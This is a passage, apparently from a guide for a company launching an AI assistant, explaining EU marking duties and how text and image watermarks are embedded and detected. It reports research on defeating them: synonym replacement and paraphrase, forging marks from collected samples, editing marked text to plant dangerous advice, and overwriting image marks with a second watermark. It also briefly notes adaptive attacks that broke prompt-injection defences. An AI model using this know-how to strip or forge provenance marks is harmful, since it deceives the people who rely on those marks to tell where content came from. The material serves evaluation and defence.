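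A valid record proves only that the holder of a certain key made certain statements about a certain file, not that the statements are true. Someone could display a generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its photographs, and the camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph. If the company's private key leaked, a forger could sign anything in the company's name until the authority withdrew the certificate. The company should therefore keep the key in hardware that can sign with it but never reveals it.

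### Classifiers that guess from style

Many products sold as "AI detectors" are classifiers, programs trained on examples of human and AI content to guess which kind a new item resembles. They do not look for a mark. The EU code calls their method forensic detection.

Unlike watermark detectors, classifiers can sometimes catch content from an unmarked model, but their error rate depends on how closely a new item resembles their training examples. That rate can rise when a new model comes out, and a classifier can consistently misjudge a person whose ordinary writing resembles a chatbot's. A watermark detector looks for a pattern chosen with a secret key, so a person's writing should match it only by chance, whatever their style.

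When the code was drafted, forensic methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements. Signatories may add them to their detectors but must, as far as technically feasible, say which method produced each result. A school told that something is "AI-generated" should therefore be able to tell whether that result is based on a signed record, a watermark or a forensic estimate.

### Properties that pull against each other

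Five properties largely determine how useful a watermark is.

- Detectability is how well the detector separates marked from unmarked content when nobody has altered it.
- Quality is how little the mark worsens the content.
- Robustness is how well the mark survives changes, whether accidental or deliberate.
- Resistance to forgery is how hard it is for an outsider to make content appear marked when it should not.
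- Capacity is how many bits of information the mark can hold.

A simplified example shows why a designer cannot maximise all of them. Suppose a watermark makes tiny changes at 10,000 places in a picture, up at some and down at others, following a secret pattern. The detector, which has the pattern, adds up how well the picture matches it at each place. For unmarked pictures, the total averages 0, and natural variation gives it a standard deviation of 100. If each change is 5% as large as the natural variation at that place, the total for marked pictures averages 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. A threshold of 233 then gives a false positive rate of 1% and catches 99.6% of marked pictures.

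Now suppose compression halves the strength of the mark. The average falls to 250, barely above the threshold, and the detector catches only 57% of marked pictures. The company could compensate by doubling the strength of the mark, which would reduce picture quality, or by lowering the threshold, which would produce more false positives.

Making the mark carry more information also makes it harder to read reliably. If the same mark has to hold a 100-bit message, each bit gets only 100 of the 10,000 places. The total for each bit then averages 5 in one direction or the other, with a standard deviation of 10, so the detector misreads about 31% of the bits. To make each bit as clear as the original yes-or-no mark, every change would have to be ten times as large. Real watermarks use the available space more efficiently, but a longer message still requires larger changes or leads to more errors.

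A text's length matters for a similar reason. The signal grows in proportion to the number of places where the text can carry the mark, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Other things being equal, a 200-token answer therefore has less than a third of the signal-to-noise ratio of a 2,000-token one.

Robustness can also conflict with resistance to forgery. A mark that survives small edits will also survive a small edit that changes the meaning. Someone could ask the assistant for a harmless picture of a politician at a dinner, paint an envelope of cash into the politician's hand, and truthfully report that the picture carries the company's watermark. Any edit breaks signed metadata, but an outsider can't forge it without the key. The best argument for the code's two layers is that each makes up for the other's weakness.

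Forgers may also want to add a mark to a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as fake. A public detector makes it easier to add or remove a mark, because an attacker can keep altering a picture and resubmitting it until the detector's result changes. The code requires both open public access and security measures to protect the marking method, so providers will have to balance the two, for example by limiting how many queries one person can make.

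The legal terms only partly match these properties. Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, but its four terms do not include quality, capacity or resistance to forgery. In the guidelines, reliability means telling AI content from other content under normal conditions, and robustness means still doing so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. The IPTC thinks no current technology meets all four requirements, so the meaning of "technically feasible" is likely to matter a great deal in any dispute.

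### Marks for the assistant

The company's plan could look like this.

| Output | Visible label | C2PA record | Watermark | Stored record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Optional button | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text in the chat window, over 200 tokens | No | Not possible | Yes | No |
| Documents to download | Optional button | Yes | Yes, unless very short | No |
| The user's own photo after minor edits | No | Keep and update any existing record | No | No |
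| Scripts and other code | No | No | No | No |

The visible label is optional because the duty to label a deepfake falls on the deployer, and a user who wants an illustration for a birthday card doesn't need a label. If the company launched in China, it would have to add visible labels itself. The company leaves out stored records because the users most worth catching could turn them off, and everyone else would lose some privacy for little benefit.

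In the EU, the watermark only needs to hold a short code for the company and the system. The Commission's guidelines say that marks should show how content came about and not who made it, so the company should not include a user's account number. California requires a longer list of details, but an identifier that links to a web page would cover it once the assistant has enough users for that law to apply.

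The text watermark depends on the model's developer, because the company can't normally change how the model chooses its words. The licence should therefore require the developer to apply the watermark, provide a detector for it, and keep old text detectable after the model changes. The company should find out whether the developer will agree to these terms before signing, since it would remain liable for unmarked text if the developer refused.

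The company would also benefit from signing the code. It is a small company, and following measures the Commission has already accepted would cost it less than satisfying several national authorities with its own method. It should also choose a shared detector now, because its launch is planned in ten weeks, at about the same time as the February 2027 deadline for interoperability.

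## How text watermarks are embedded and detected

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text by letting a secret key influence the model's choice wherever several words would do. A detector with the same key counts how often the text uses the words the key favors. If a long passage uses them more often than chance would explain, it probably came from the model.

### How a model picks its next token

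A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary, which often contains 100,000 or more, a score called a logit. The software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

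Suppose an assistant is writing a story and has reached "The lighthouse stood on a". The model might give "cliff" a probability of 40%, "hill" 30%, "rock" 20% and "headland" 10%. Most products draw the next token at random according to these probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one, because this makes the writing more varied. A text watermark changes how the software makes that draw, so it works only where more than one token is plausible.

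### The green-list scheme

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme that favours a different set of tokens at each step. A program feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a hash function. The result looks random but is always the same for the same key and token. The program uses this result to split the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list, then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the logit of every green token.

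```
to write each token:
    logits = model(prompt and text so far)
    seed   = hash(secret key, preceding token)
    green  = a share γ of the vocabulary, picked using the seed
    add δ to the logit of every green token
    turn the logits into probabilities and draw one token

to check a text:
    for each different pair (preceding token, token):
        rebuild the green list from the key and the preceding token
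        add 1 to T
        if the token is green, add 1 to g
    z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))
    report a watermark if z is above the threshold
```

A bonus of 1 multiplies the weight of each green token by e before the software rescales the probabilities. If "hill" and "headland" are green, the lighthouse sentence changes like this.

| Token | List | Unmarked | With a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
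| cliff | Red | 40% | 24% |
| hill | Green | 30% | 48% |
| rock | Red | 20% | 12% |
| headland | Green | 10% | 16% |

The chance of a green token rises from 40% to 64%. Red tokens remain possible, so the model can still write "cliff" if nothing else fits. The lists change with the preceding token, so the scheme doesn't favour "hill" throughout the story.

The detector needs the key and the program that splits text into tokens, but not the model. In its formula, T is the number of tokens scored, g is the number of green tokens among them, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count if each token independently has a chance γ of being green, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds γT. The detector counts each pair only once because a phrase that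 appears 20 times would otherwise repeat the same coincidence 20 times.

Suppose the assistant writes 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector finds 130 green tokens. Then z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. This is well above 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so the detector flags the text. By the normal approximation, only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score this high.

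### What editing does to the score

If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, more than a quarter of the scores lose their signal, because each score depends on the preceding token as well as the token itself. Both tokens are unchanged only 0.75², or 56%, of the time. The excess of green tokens therefore falls from 30 to about 17, and the expected z falls to about 2.4. If the green list depends on four preceding tokens, all five tokens must be unchanged, and the expected z falls to about 1.0.

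| Preceding tokens used | Scores that keep their signal | Expected z | Chance of passing 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 3.2 | 80% |
| One | 56% | 2.4 | 52% |
| Four | 24% | 1.0 | 9% |

The last column assumes that z varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1. The row with no preceding tokens describes the variant in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2024), which uses one green list for the whole text. This variant survives editing best, but an outsider can work out one fixed list more easily than thousands of changing ones.

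### Aaronson's method

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, described another method in a 2022 lecture. It does not change the model's probabilities but replaces the random draw that selects each token. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding text determine a number u between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the largest value of u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

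| Token | p | u | u^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cliff | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| hill | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| rock | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| headland | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Here the program writes "hill". "Headland" has a higher u, but its low probability gives it a smaller u^(1/p). Over many keys, this rule picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. This is because −ln(u)/p behaves like the wait for the first ring of a bell that rings at random, on average p times an hour. If each token has such a bell, the token with the largest u^(1/p) has the shortest wait. The chance that a particular token's bell rings first is its share of all the ringing, which is p.

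The detector doesn't have the probabilities, but it can recompute u for each token in the text. It adds up −ln(1 − u), which is large when u is close to 1. In unmarked text this term averages 1 per token, so 200 tokens give a total of about 200 with a standard deviation of about 14. If the model had two equally likely choices at every step, the average in marked text would be 1.5 and the total about 300, seven standard deviations higher.

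### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every later Claude model would carry the same type of watermark, which users cannot switch off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a tournament between them. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's value, and the candidate with the higher value advances.

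In a small tournament, the program might draw "cliff", "hill", "cliff" and "rock". If the first-round values are 0 for "cliff", 1 for "hill" and 0 for "rock", then "hill" beats the first "cliff". The second "cliff" ties with "rock", and the program picks one at random, perhaps "rock". The second round uses new values, and if "hill" gets 1 and "rock" gets 0, the assistant writes "hill". The detector recomputes the values for every token in the text and averages them. With values of 0 and 1, the average should be near 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

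More rounds give a stronger mark, because the winning token has to do well in each. The method also has a setting that strengthens the mark by distorting the model's probabilities.

Google has made SynthID-Text open source, and developers can use it through the Hugging Face Transformers library. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can therefore add the watermark itself.

### What "distortion-free" means

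A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over all possible keys, each token appears with the probability the unmarked model gave it. The engineer Goedecke gives the example of a model that prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20%. With a distortion-free watermark, the model still writes "grey" 20% of the time. Aaronson's method has this property, and so does SynthID-Text in its non-distorting setting. When two different candidates meet in a SynthID-Text match, each is equally likely, averaged over keys, to have the higher value and win.

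The green-list scheme distorts the probabilities even on average. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, with one on each list. A bonus of 1 raises the more likely token to 96% when it is green and lowers it to 77% when it is red. The average is 86%, so the model chooses the less likely one about 14% of the time instead of 10%.

A distortion-free mark can still reduce variety. Aaronson's method always makes the same choice when the key, the preceding text and the probabilities are the same, so a user who asks for an opening line in ten separate conversations could get the same one ten times. Each line would look normal by itself, so a test of single answers would miss the problem. One solution, described in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, is to hold several sets of keys and secretly pick one for each request.

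Evidence so far suggests that watermarking has little effect on text quality. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers in nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in users' preferences, though only Google has seen the detailed data. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models. In prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random number that starts the sampling. In code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other.

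These results don't establish how the mark affects Claude or Gemini today, because outsiders don't know the settings and can't compare outputs with the mark on and off. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this secrecy is a more serious failing than watermarking itself. When Anthropic announced its mark, some users cancelled their subscriptions because they feared it would lower quality, and nobody outside the company could show whether it did.

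### Why code, mathematics and short answers are hard to mark

Entropy measures how much choice there is for the next token. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all candidate tokens, in bits, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and the lighthouse sentence gives about 1.85. If one token has a 99% probability and another 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

Code often has very low entropy. After `for i in range`, the next character is almost certainly an opening bracket. The next symbol in much of a mathematical derivation is just as predictable, as is "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The bracket may well be green, but it isn't evidence of a watermark because the model would have written it anyway.

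The signal drops steeply. The table below uses the green-list scheme with a bonus of 1 and assumes two candidates at every step, one on each list.

| Probability of the likelier token | Average chance of a green token | Tokens needed for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 75 |
| 90% | 59.6% | About 430 |
| 99% | 51.2% | About 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 50.1% | About 2.9 million |

Real code mixes predictable tokens with freer choices, such as variable names and the wording of comments, so it carries more signal than the bottom rows suggest. But Nemecek and colleagues found that detection on code was still close to chance. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents watermarks designed specifically for such predictable text. The EU's exemption for source code therefore makes little practical difference, since the watermarks in use today would rarely identify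 generated code.

A stronger bonus could embed a stronger signal in code, but only by making the model choose tokens to which it assigns a low probability. This could introduce a bug into a script, whereas in a poem it might produce an odd adjective.

Short answers have too few tokens to detect a watermark reliably, even when the model has plenty of choice at each step. A 20-token reply with 13 green tokens has the same 65% share as the earlier example, but its z is only 1.3.

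### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that a method had been ready for about a year while staff debated whether to release it. OpenAI worried that people could easily get around it, and that detection would most disadvantage people who rely on AI to write in a second language.

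In response to the EU's marking duty, OpenAI announced a new watermarking method called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on 5 October 2026. It described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Business customers elsewhere can switch the mark on, but only approved researchers and organisations can use the detector.

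textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up. 科学网's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), an interview with the method's first author, Xiang Li, explains this with a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, so the mark is distortion-free. But whichever key OpenAI uses, the model can still write either word, whereas Aaronson's method would leave it no choice.

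The cost of this tilt can be calculated. An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88, so the key has used up about 12% of the randomness. textGrain sets a maximum for that share, called the entropy budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give the full procedure. At each step, the program divides the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to fill a table with a random score for each block in each of m columns. It then solves this problem:

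```
choose shares π(b, j) for every block b and column j
to maximise   the sum of π(b, j) × score(b, j)
so that       each block's shares add up to the model's probability for it
              each column's shares add up to 1/m
              the entropy lost is at most β × the model's entropy
```

Here β is the entropy budget. At each step, the program picks a block according to the shares in one column, then draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's probabilities. The detector converts the score of each chosen block to a number between 0 and 1 and adds these numbers up as Aaronson's detector does. It scores repeated text only the first time it appears.

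OpenAI published test results at a target false positive rate of 1%. The first three rows below come from *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), and the last three come from the interview.

| Text | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Mathematics | "Substantially lower" |
| 400 tokens, before editing | 92% |
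| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% replaced | 17% |

A simple calculation also predicts that replacing tokens weakens detection. textGrain scores each token using that token and the four before it, so replacing 10% of the tokens at random leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. If every passage had the same strength of signal, a detection rate of 92% would fall to about 45% with 10% of tokens replaced and about 7% with 25% replaced. The measured rates are higher, perhaps because passages vary and the most strongly marked ones survive. They still show that someone can usually defeat the detector by spending a few minutes replacing words with synonyms. OpenAI itself warns that good results under ideal conditions do not "guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

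OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss of quality when it tested its Astra model on several standard benchmarks with the watermark on. Benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, so they might not reveal a change in style or variety.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain, which limits the key's influence, is harder to detect than Aaronson's mark in text that is both heavily edited and predictable. They consider a text of n tokens in which the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks like n^(−p), and the chance that the model picks anything but the most likely token shrinks like n^(−q). As n grows, reliable detection requires p + q < 1/2 for textGrain but only 2p + q < 1 for Aaronson's mark. If q is 0.4, p must stay below 0.1 for textGrain and below 0.3 for Aaronson's mark. In a text of 10,000 tokens, more than roughly 40% of tokens would need to keep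 the mark for textGrain, and more than roughly 6% for Aaronson's mark. These percentages are only a rough guide because the theorem is about very long texts.

If the text does not become more predictable, q is 0 and the two conditions are the same. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that the entropy budget does not cause the weakness, by constructing a toy scheme that gives up the same amount of entropy but remains detectable where textGrain does not. The weakness comes from using a small, fixed number of columns, so OpenAI could in principle reduce it by using more, though this would require more computing.

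It is hard to say which company has the best watermark because each ran its own comparison on text it chose. According to Rijo, OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. In December 2026 Mistral reported that its own method detected 91% to 95% of marked 256-token answers at a false positive target of 0.1%, ahead of textGrain and SynthID-Text when all three reduced variety by the same amount. A buyer would learn more by testing the methods on the kind of text its users request.

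### Why 1% may not mean 1%

The false positive rates above assume that a detector behaves as the theory predicts. For most schemes, the theory predicts only the average rate over all possible keys, but a company uses one key for a long time. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company with the tenth key would wrongly flag ten times as many texts as it expected.

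Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, measured how often a watermark key flags too many unmarked texts. They tested 1,000 keys for each scheme on collections of up to 10,000 unmarked texts and counted a key as bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of them when the target false-positive rate was 1%. For the green-list scheme and Aaronson's method, about 10% of keys were bad on ordinary web text because of common words. If a key happens to put many common nouns on the green list after "the", almost every English text scores too high.

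Using four preceding tokens removes most of this problem, because each run of four tokens is rare. In a simplified version of the green-list scheme, the share of bad keys fell from 11.8% to zero on web text, but only from 8.1% to 1.6% on code, because programmers copy the same licence notices and templates into many files. Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and found that at most 4.5% of its keys were bad on any collection.

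SynthID-Text's main published detector has no formula for the threshold, so its operator sets one by running the detector on a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold using web text, the detector worked well on similar text. On Python code, it performed badly with every key, and with the average key it flagged more than a third of the unmarked files. The researchers believe Google uses a version of this detector but could not confirm it.

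For schemes with a formula, they recommend a much stricter threshold. To keep the overall risk at 1% even with an unlucky key, the detector should flag only texts with scores that would arise by chance 0.0025% of the time. That raises the z threshold from 2.33 to about 4.06, which the 200-token example, at 4.2, would still just pass. At the stricter threshold, the green-list scheme and textGrain detected unedited 1,000-token texts almost as well as before. Detection fell more for shorter texts, and light editing would push many of them below the threshold.

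### Paraphrase and translation

Rewording a text removes most of the watermark signal because it replaces many tokens and changes what precedes the others. Translation replaces nearly all the tokens. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that both greatly reduce detection, while watermarks largely survive light edits. Those edits must be very light, given how much textGrain lost when one word in ten changed.

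In August 2026, users argued publicly about Anthropic's watermark, making claims that went beyond this evidence. Some complained that it was useless because anyone could remove it, while others complained that it was impossible to escape. A program said to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

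Defenders of text watermarks reply that many people never edit what they copy. Li expects textGrain to deal mainly with text that people pass on unchanged. This is a reasonable argument for marking spam or careless news sites, which produce a lot of text with little effort, but it is weak for catching cheating at school, because students who edit the text would escape while those who don't know about the watermark would be caught.

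Designers can make marks last longer by relying on longer passages or by using fewer preceding tokens, though using fewer tokens produces more bad keys and makes forgery easier. Li also suggests putting the mark in the meaning or structure of a passage instead of its individual tokens, and combining the mark with other statistical signs of AI writing. Both are still research problems, and an impossibility theorem that also covers images limits how far any such improvement can go.

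### Forged text marks

A forger who wants to attribute an offensive text to the company's assistant can collect a large amount of marked text and look for tokens that follow certain others unusually often. With the green-list scheme, those tokens are probably green, so the forger can favour them in a new text without learning the key.

The number of preceding tokens also affects how hard a watermark is to forge. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one preceding token, there are 100,000 green lists, and an attacker needs only those that follow common words. With four preceding tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, and most never appear in the attacker's collection. According to earlier work summarised by Dao and colleagues, marks that use more preceding tokens are harder to forge but easier to remove. A provider can also change its key regularly to make old samples useless to an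 attacker, but its detector must then try every past key, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive.

An easier forgery is to edit text that already has a watermark, as with the politician's picture. Suppose the assistant writes 200 tokens of sensible advice about a medicine, and someone changes "do not exceed" to "always exceed". If each score depends on a token and the four before it, changing one token affects only five scores, which would lower z from 4.24 to about 4.14. The detector would still report a watermark, and the dangerous advice would appear to come from the company. Making each score depend on more preceding tokens wouldn't prevent this. The company would need a signed copy or a log of the original answer to show what the assistant wrote.

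A watermark can mislead even without an attacker. If a user writes a letter and asks an AI assistant to improve the style, the new wording may carry the mark even though the ideas are the user's. Li says current methods cannot distinguish text that AI wrote from text that it polished. A positive result is therefore evidence that the model produced some of the wording, but only weak evidence of who the author was.

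### What to ask the model's developer

Besides a promise in the licence that the text carries a watermark, the company should ask for detection rates on 200-token answers, the shortest length for which the EU's code requires a mark, and on the kinds of text its users request. The results should cover Spanish as well as English, because Li warns that settings tuned on English don't carry over directly to Chinese, and the same could be true of other languages. With matched samples generated with the watermark on and off, the company could check quality for itself.

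The company should also ask how the developer assigns its keys. If every business customer has a separate key, the developer can identify which customer a text came from by finding the key that matches, even though the text contains no name or number. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key. A separate key for the company might help trace the assistant's output, but a separate key for each of its users would make the watermark a means of surveillance. The licence should therefore prohibit per-user keys and give an independent auditor the right to check.

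## How image, audio and video watermarks work and how well they hold

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a short text answer does. Even a small picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels, and nobody notices if most of them become very slightly lighter or darker. A developer can add the watermark to the finished picture or to the random noise the model makes it from.

### Marking the finished picture

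Google's SynthID marks finished pictures. One neural network, the encoder, adds the mark, and another, the decoder, looks for it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trains the two together. In simplified form, the training looks like this:

```
repeat many times:
    take a picture and a random message
    marked  = encoder(picture, message)
    altered = marked picture after a random crop, blur, rotation or compression
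    answer  = decoder(altered)
    adjust both networks so that
        the answer matches the message
        the marked picture stays very close to the original
also show the decoder altered pictures without a mark, which it should reject
```

Because the image is altered between the two networks, the encoder learns to put the mark where it stays readable after cropping and compression. The limit on visible change stops the encoder from just making the mark stronger. Google detects the mark separately from reading its message, so the mark can still be found in a damaged picture when the message is unreadable.

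Automatic measures of picture quality missed obvious flaws, so Google relied mainly on people to judge it. Its engineers compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, with the aim that they would pick out the marked one only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Black-and-white photographs, logos and nearly uniform pictures were the hardest to mark invisibly. A provider can leave such pictures unmarked, but its detector will then miss them.

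By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday alterations, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It detected 99.98% of marked pictures when the alterations varied randomly in strength and 99.72% at the harshest settings. The figures for the best rival, Meta's WAM, were 90.6% and 83.4%. The test included no deliberate attacks, and it probably favours SynthID-O because Google chose the alterations and designed its mark to survive changes of this kind.

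SynthID-O's message is 136 bits long, and after random alterations the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly, an average of more than one wrong bit for every two images. If the errors were independent, only about 57% of messages would have no errors (0.9959¹³⁶). A provider that wants to use the message therefore has to reserve some of the bits for error correction.

### Why cropping can do more damage than darkening

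Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, studied watermark designs that divide a picture into a grid of squares and store part of the message in each. On a standard measure, halving a picture's brightness changes its pixels almost as much as cropping away half its area. Yet the decoder misread only 0.01% of the message bits in the darkened picture, compared with 49% in the one that was cropped and enlarged to its old size, which is no better than guessing. Darkening leaves every square in place, but cropping moves them, so the decoder reads the wrong parts of the picture.

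Longer messages need smaller squares, which makes the problem worse. In a 256-by-256-pixel picture, a 10-degree rotation corrupted 22% of the bits in a 64-bit message and 50% in a 16,384-bit message. A control with four bits in each square suggested that the size of the squares matters much more than the length of the message.

JPEG compression is also hard to train against because it rounds numbers off. To adjust the encoder, the training software has to calculate how a tiny change in the marked picture would affect the decoder's output, and rounding breaks that calculation. Developers can use a smooth imitation of JPEG, or they can freeze the encoder and train only the decoder on pictures with real compression. Bistroń and Piotrowski tried the second approach, and the share of wrong bits at JPEG quality 75 rose from 29% to 40%. The frozen encoder had never been adjusted for compression,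 and they think the information was already lost before the picture reached the decoder.

The study tested only one decoder architecture, and SynthID's encoder, like its decoder, is trained on altered pictures, so the failure doesn't carry over to SynthID. But the result is a good reason for the company to ask any supplier of an image watermark whether compression was included in training the encoder or only the decoder.

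### Marking the starting noise

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture remains. Many work on a compressed version of the picture called a latent, which in Stable Diffusion 2.1 consists of 16,384 numbers. With some methods of removing the noise, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. These methods can also run approximately in reverse, so a detector can estimate the noise a picture came from.

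Tree-Ring, the best-known mark of this kind, hides a pattern in that noise. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, describe the procedure:

```
to make a picture:
    draw random starting noise
    split the noise into waves, from coarse to fine (a Fourier transform)
    write the secret ring pattern W into some of those waves
    turn the waves back into noise and generate the picture from it

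to check a picture:
    run the model backwards to estimate the starting noise
    split that noise into waves
    d = average difference between W and the waves at the same positions
    report a watermark if d is below the threshold
```

Tree-Ring's pattern consists of rings because a ring looks the same when rotated. Rotating the picture also rotates the waves, but the rings still line up. Tree-Ring can only show whether a mark is present. Gaussian Shading, a later scheme, uses a secret key to choose all of the starting noise and can carry a message, but it fails if the picture is rotated.

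A mark in the starting noise need not lower the quality of the picture, because the key can produce noise that looks completely ordinary. Gowal and colleagues rejected this design for Google because the detector must run a model backwards for every check, and they expect websites to check pictures far more often than people generate them. The mark also depends on the particular model, so each new generator could need its own detector. The company with the assistant has to use an encoder if its supplier's service returns only finished pictures, because it then cannot set the starting noise.

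### What changes for audio and video

The encoder design also works for sound, where the changes are too faint to hear. A provider can add the mark to sound and video while the model is still generating them, but a picture has to be finished first.

Video compression tends to damage watermarks more than JPEG does. The software predicts each frame from its neighbours and stores mainly the differences, and it decides how much detail to keep according to the content. A mark can therefore survive in one scene and be lost in another at the same setting. Video compression also usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, so many designers put the mark in the brightness. However, the detector can combine evidence from many frames.

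Neither design solves the problem of mixed content. A fraudster can put a generated voice over genuine footage, and then only the soundtrack might carry a mark. Gowal and colleagues list such partly marked content as an open problem. A detector for the assistant's videos should therefore report on sound and pictures separately.

### Deliberate removal and forgery

Some attackers try to remove or forge a mark by making small, calculated changes to the pixels. Others have a second AI model redraw the picture, or average many marked pictures to reveal a fixed pattern.

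Zhu and colleagues tested eight watermarks that work inside a diffusion model, including one of their own, against three removal and three forgery attacks. The attackers did not know the model's weights or the type of watermark, but they could use a public diffusion model as a stand-in. Two of the forgery attacks needed only one watermarked picture. Before any attack, every scheme detected all watermarked pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the result of the most effective attack on each scheme, using 100 pairs of pictures.

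| Scheme | Marked pictures still detected after removal | Forged pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 0% | 73% |
| Gaussian Shading | 0% | 100% |
| ROBIN | 0% | 95% |
| RingID | 1% | 100% |
| ZoDiac | 0% | 100% |
| Shallow Diffuse | 0% | 55% |
| SEAL | 0% | 48% |
| ISTS (their own) | 18% | 37% |

ISTS, the defence that Zhu and colleagues propose, varies the mark from picture to picture. It first generates an unmarked picture and uses its content to choose where in the noise and at which step to add the mark. It then generates the picture again with the mark. The detector works out the position and step from the content of the suspicious picture. A forger who copies the mark from a picture of a cat to a picture of a riot will probably put it in the wrong place.

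ISTS also checks for the opposite of its pattern. The strongest removal attack pushes the estimated noise away from the pattern, so far that Gaussian Shading's detector scored every attacked picture as less like the mark than any ordinary picture. A score that low is suspicious in itself, but a detector that checks only for a match ignores it.

Even so, ISTS missed the watermark in 82% of pictures after the worst removal attack, and Zhu and colleagues call its worst-case results unsatisfactory. The attacks were also designed for older schemes. An attacker who knew how ISTS chooses its positions could try to work them out from the picture, as the detector does. Nasr and colleagues broke prompt-injection defences that had also looked strong by adapting their attacks to those defences.

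### Adding a second watermark

An attacker may not need special tools to remove an image watermark. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) added a second watermark to pictures that already had one. They tried eight original marks with six added ones on two collections of pictures, for 96 combinations. Several marks disappeared almost completely when the same scheme marked the picture again with a different message.

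They then automated the attack for someone who doesn't know which watermarking scheme a picture uses. A classifier trained on only 500 pictures of each kind identified the scheme correctly for 95% of similar pictures and 88% of pictures from a new collection. The software then chose the second mark based on the scheme identified. These are the results on the new collection, at a false positive rate of 1%.

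| Original mark | Still detected | Message bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 51% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 54% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 59% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | No message |
| ZoDiac | 46% | No message |
| WAM | 86% | 71% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 75% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right. RoSteALS and WAM therefore still show that a mark is present, but their messages are too damaged to identify the source. The attack also harmed the images less than most of the redrawing attacks that Bulychev and colleagues compared it with.

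The second mark remains readable. When the two schemes differed, the second scheme's detector read about 99% of the mark's bits correctly. A checker may therefore attribute the picture to whoever marked it last, so a picture from the company's assistant could appear to come from another firm's generator.

Bulychev and colleagues did not test SynthID. Anyone can run the encoders of the eight schemes they studied, but the SynthID encoder in Google's own services is private. An outsider therefore can't easily add a second SynthID watermark to an image, although a watermark from another scheme might still interfere with the first.

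### The impossibility theorem

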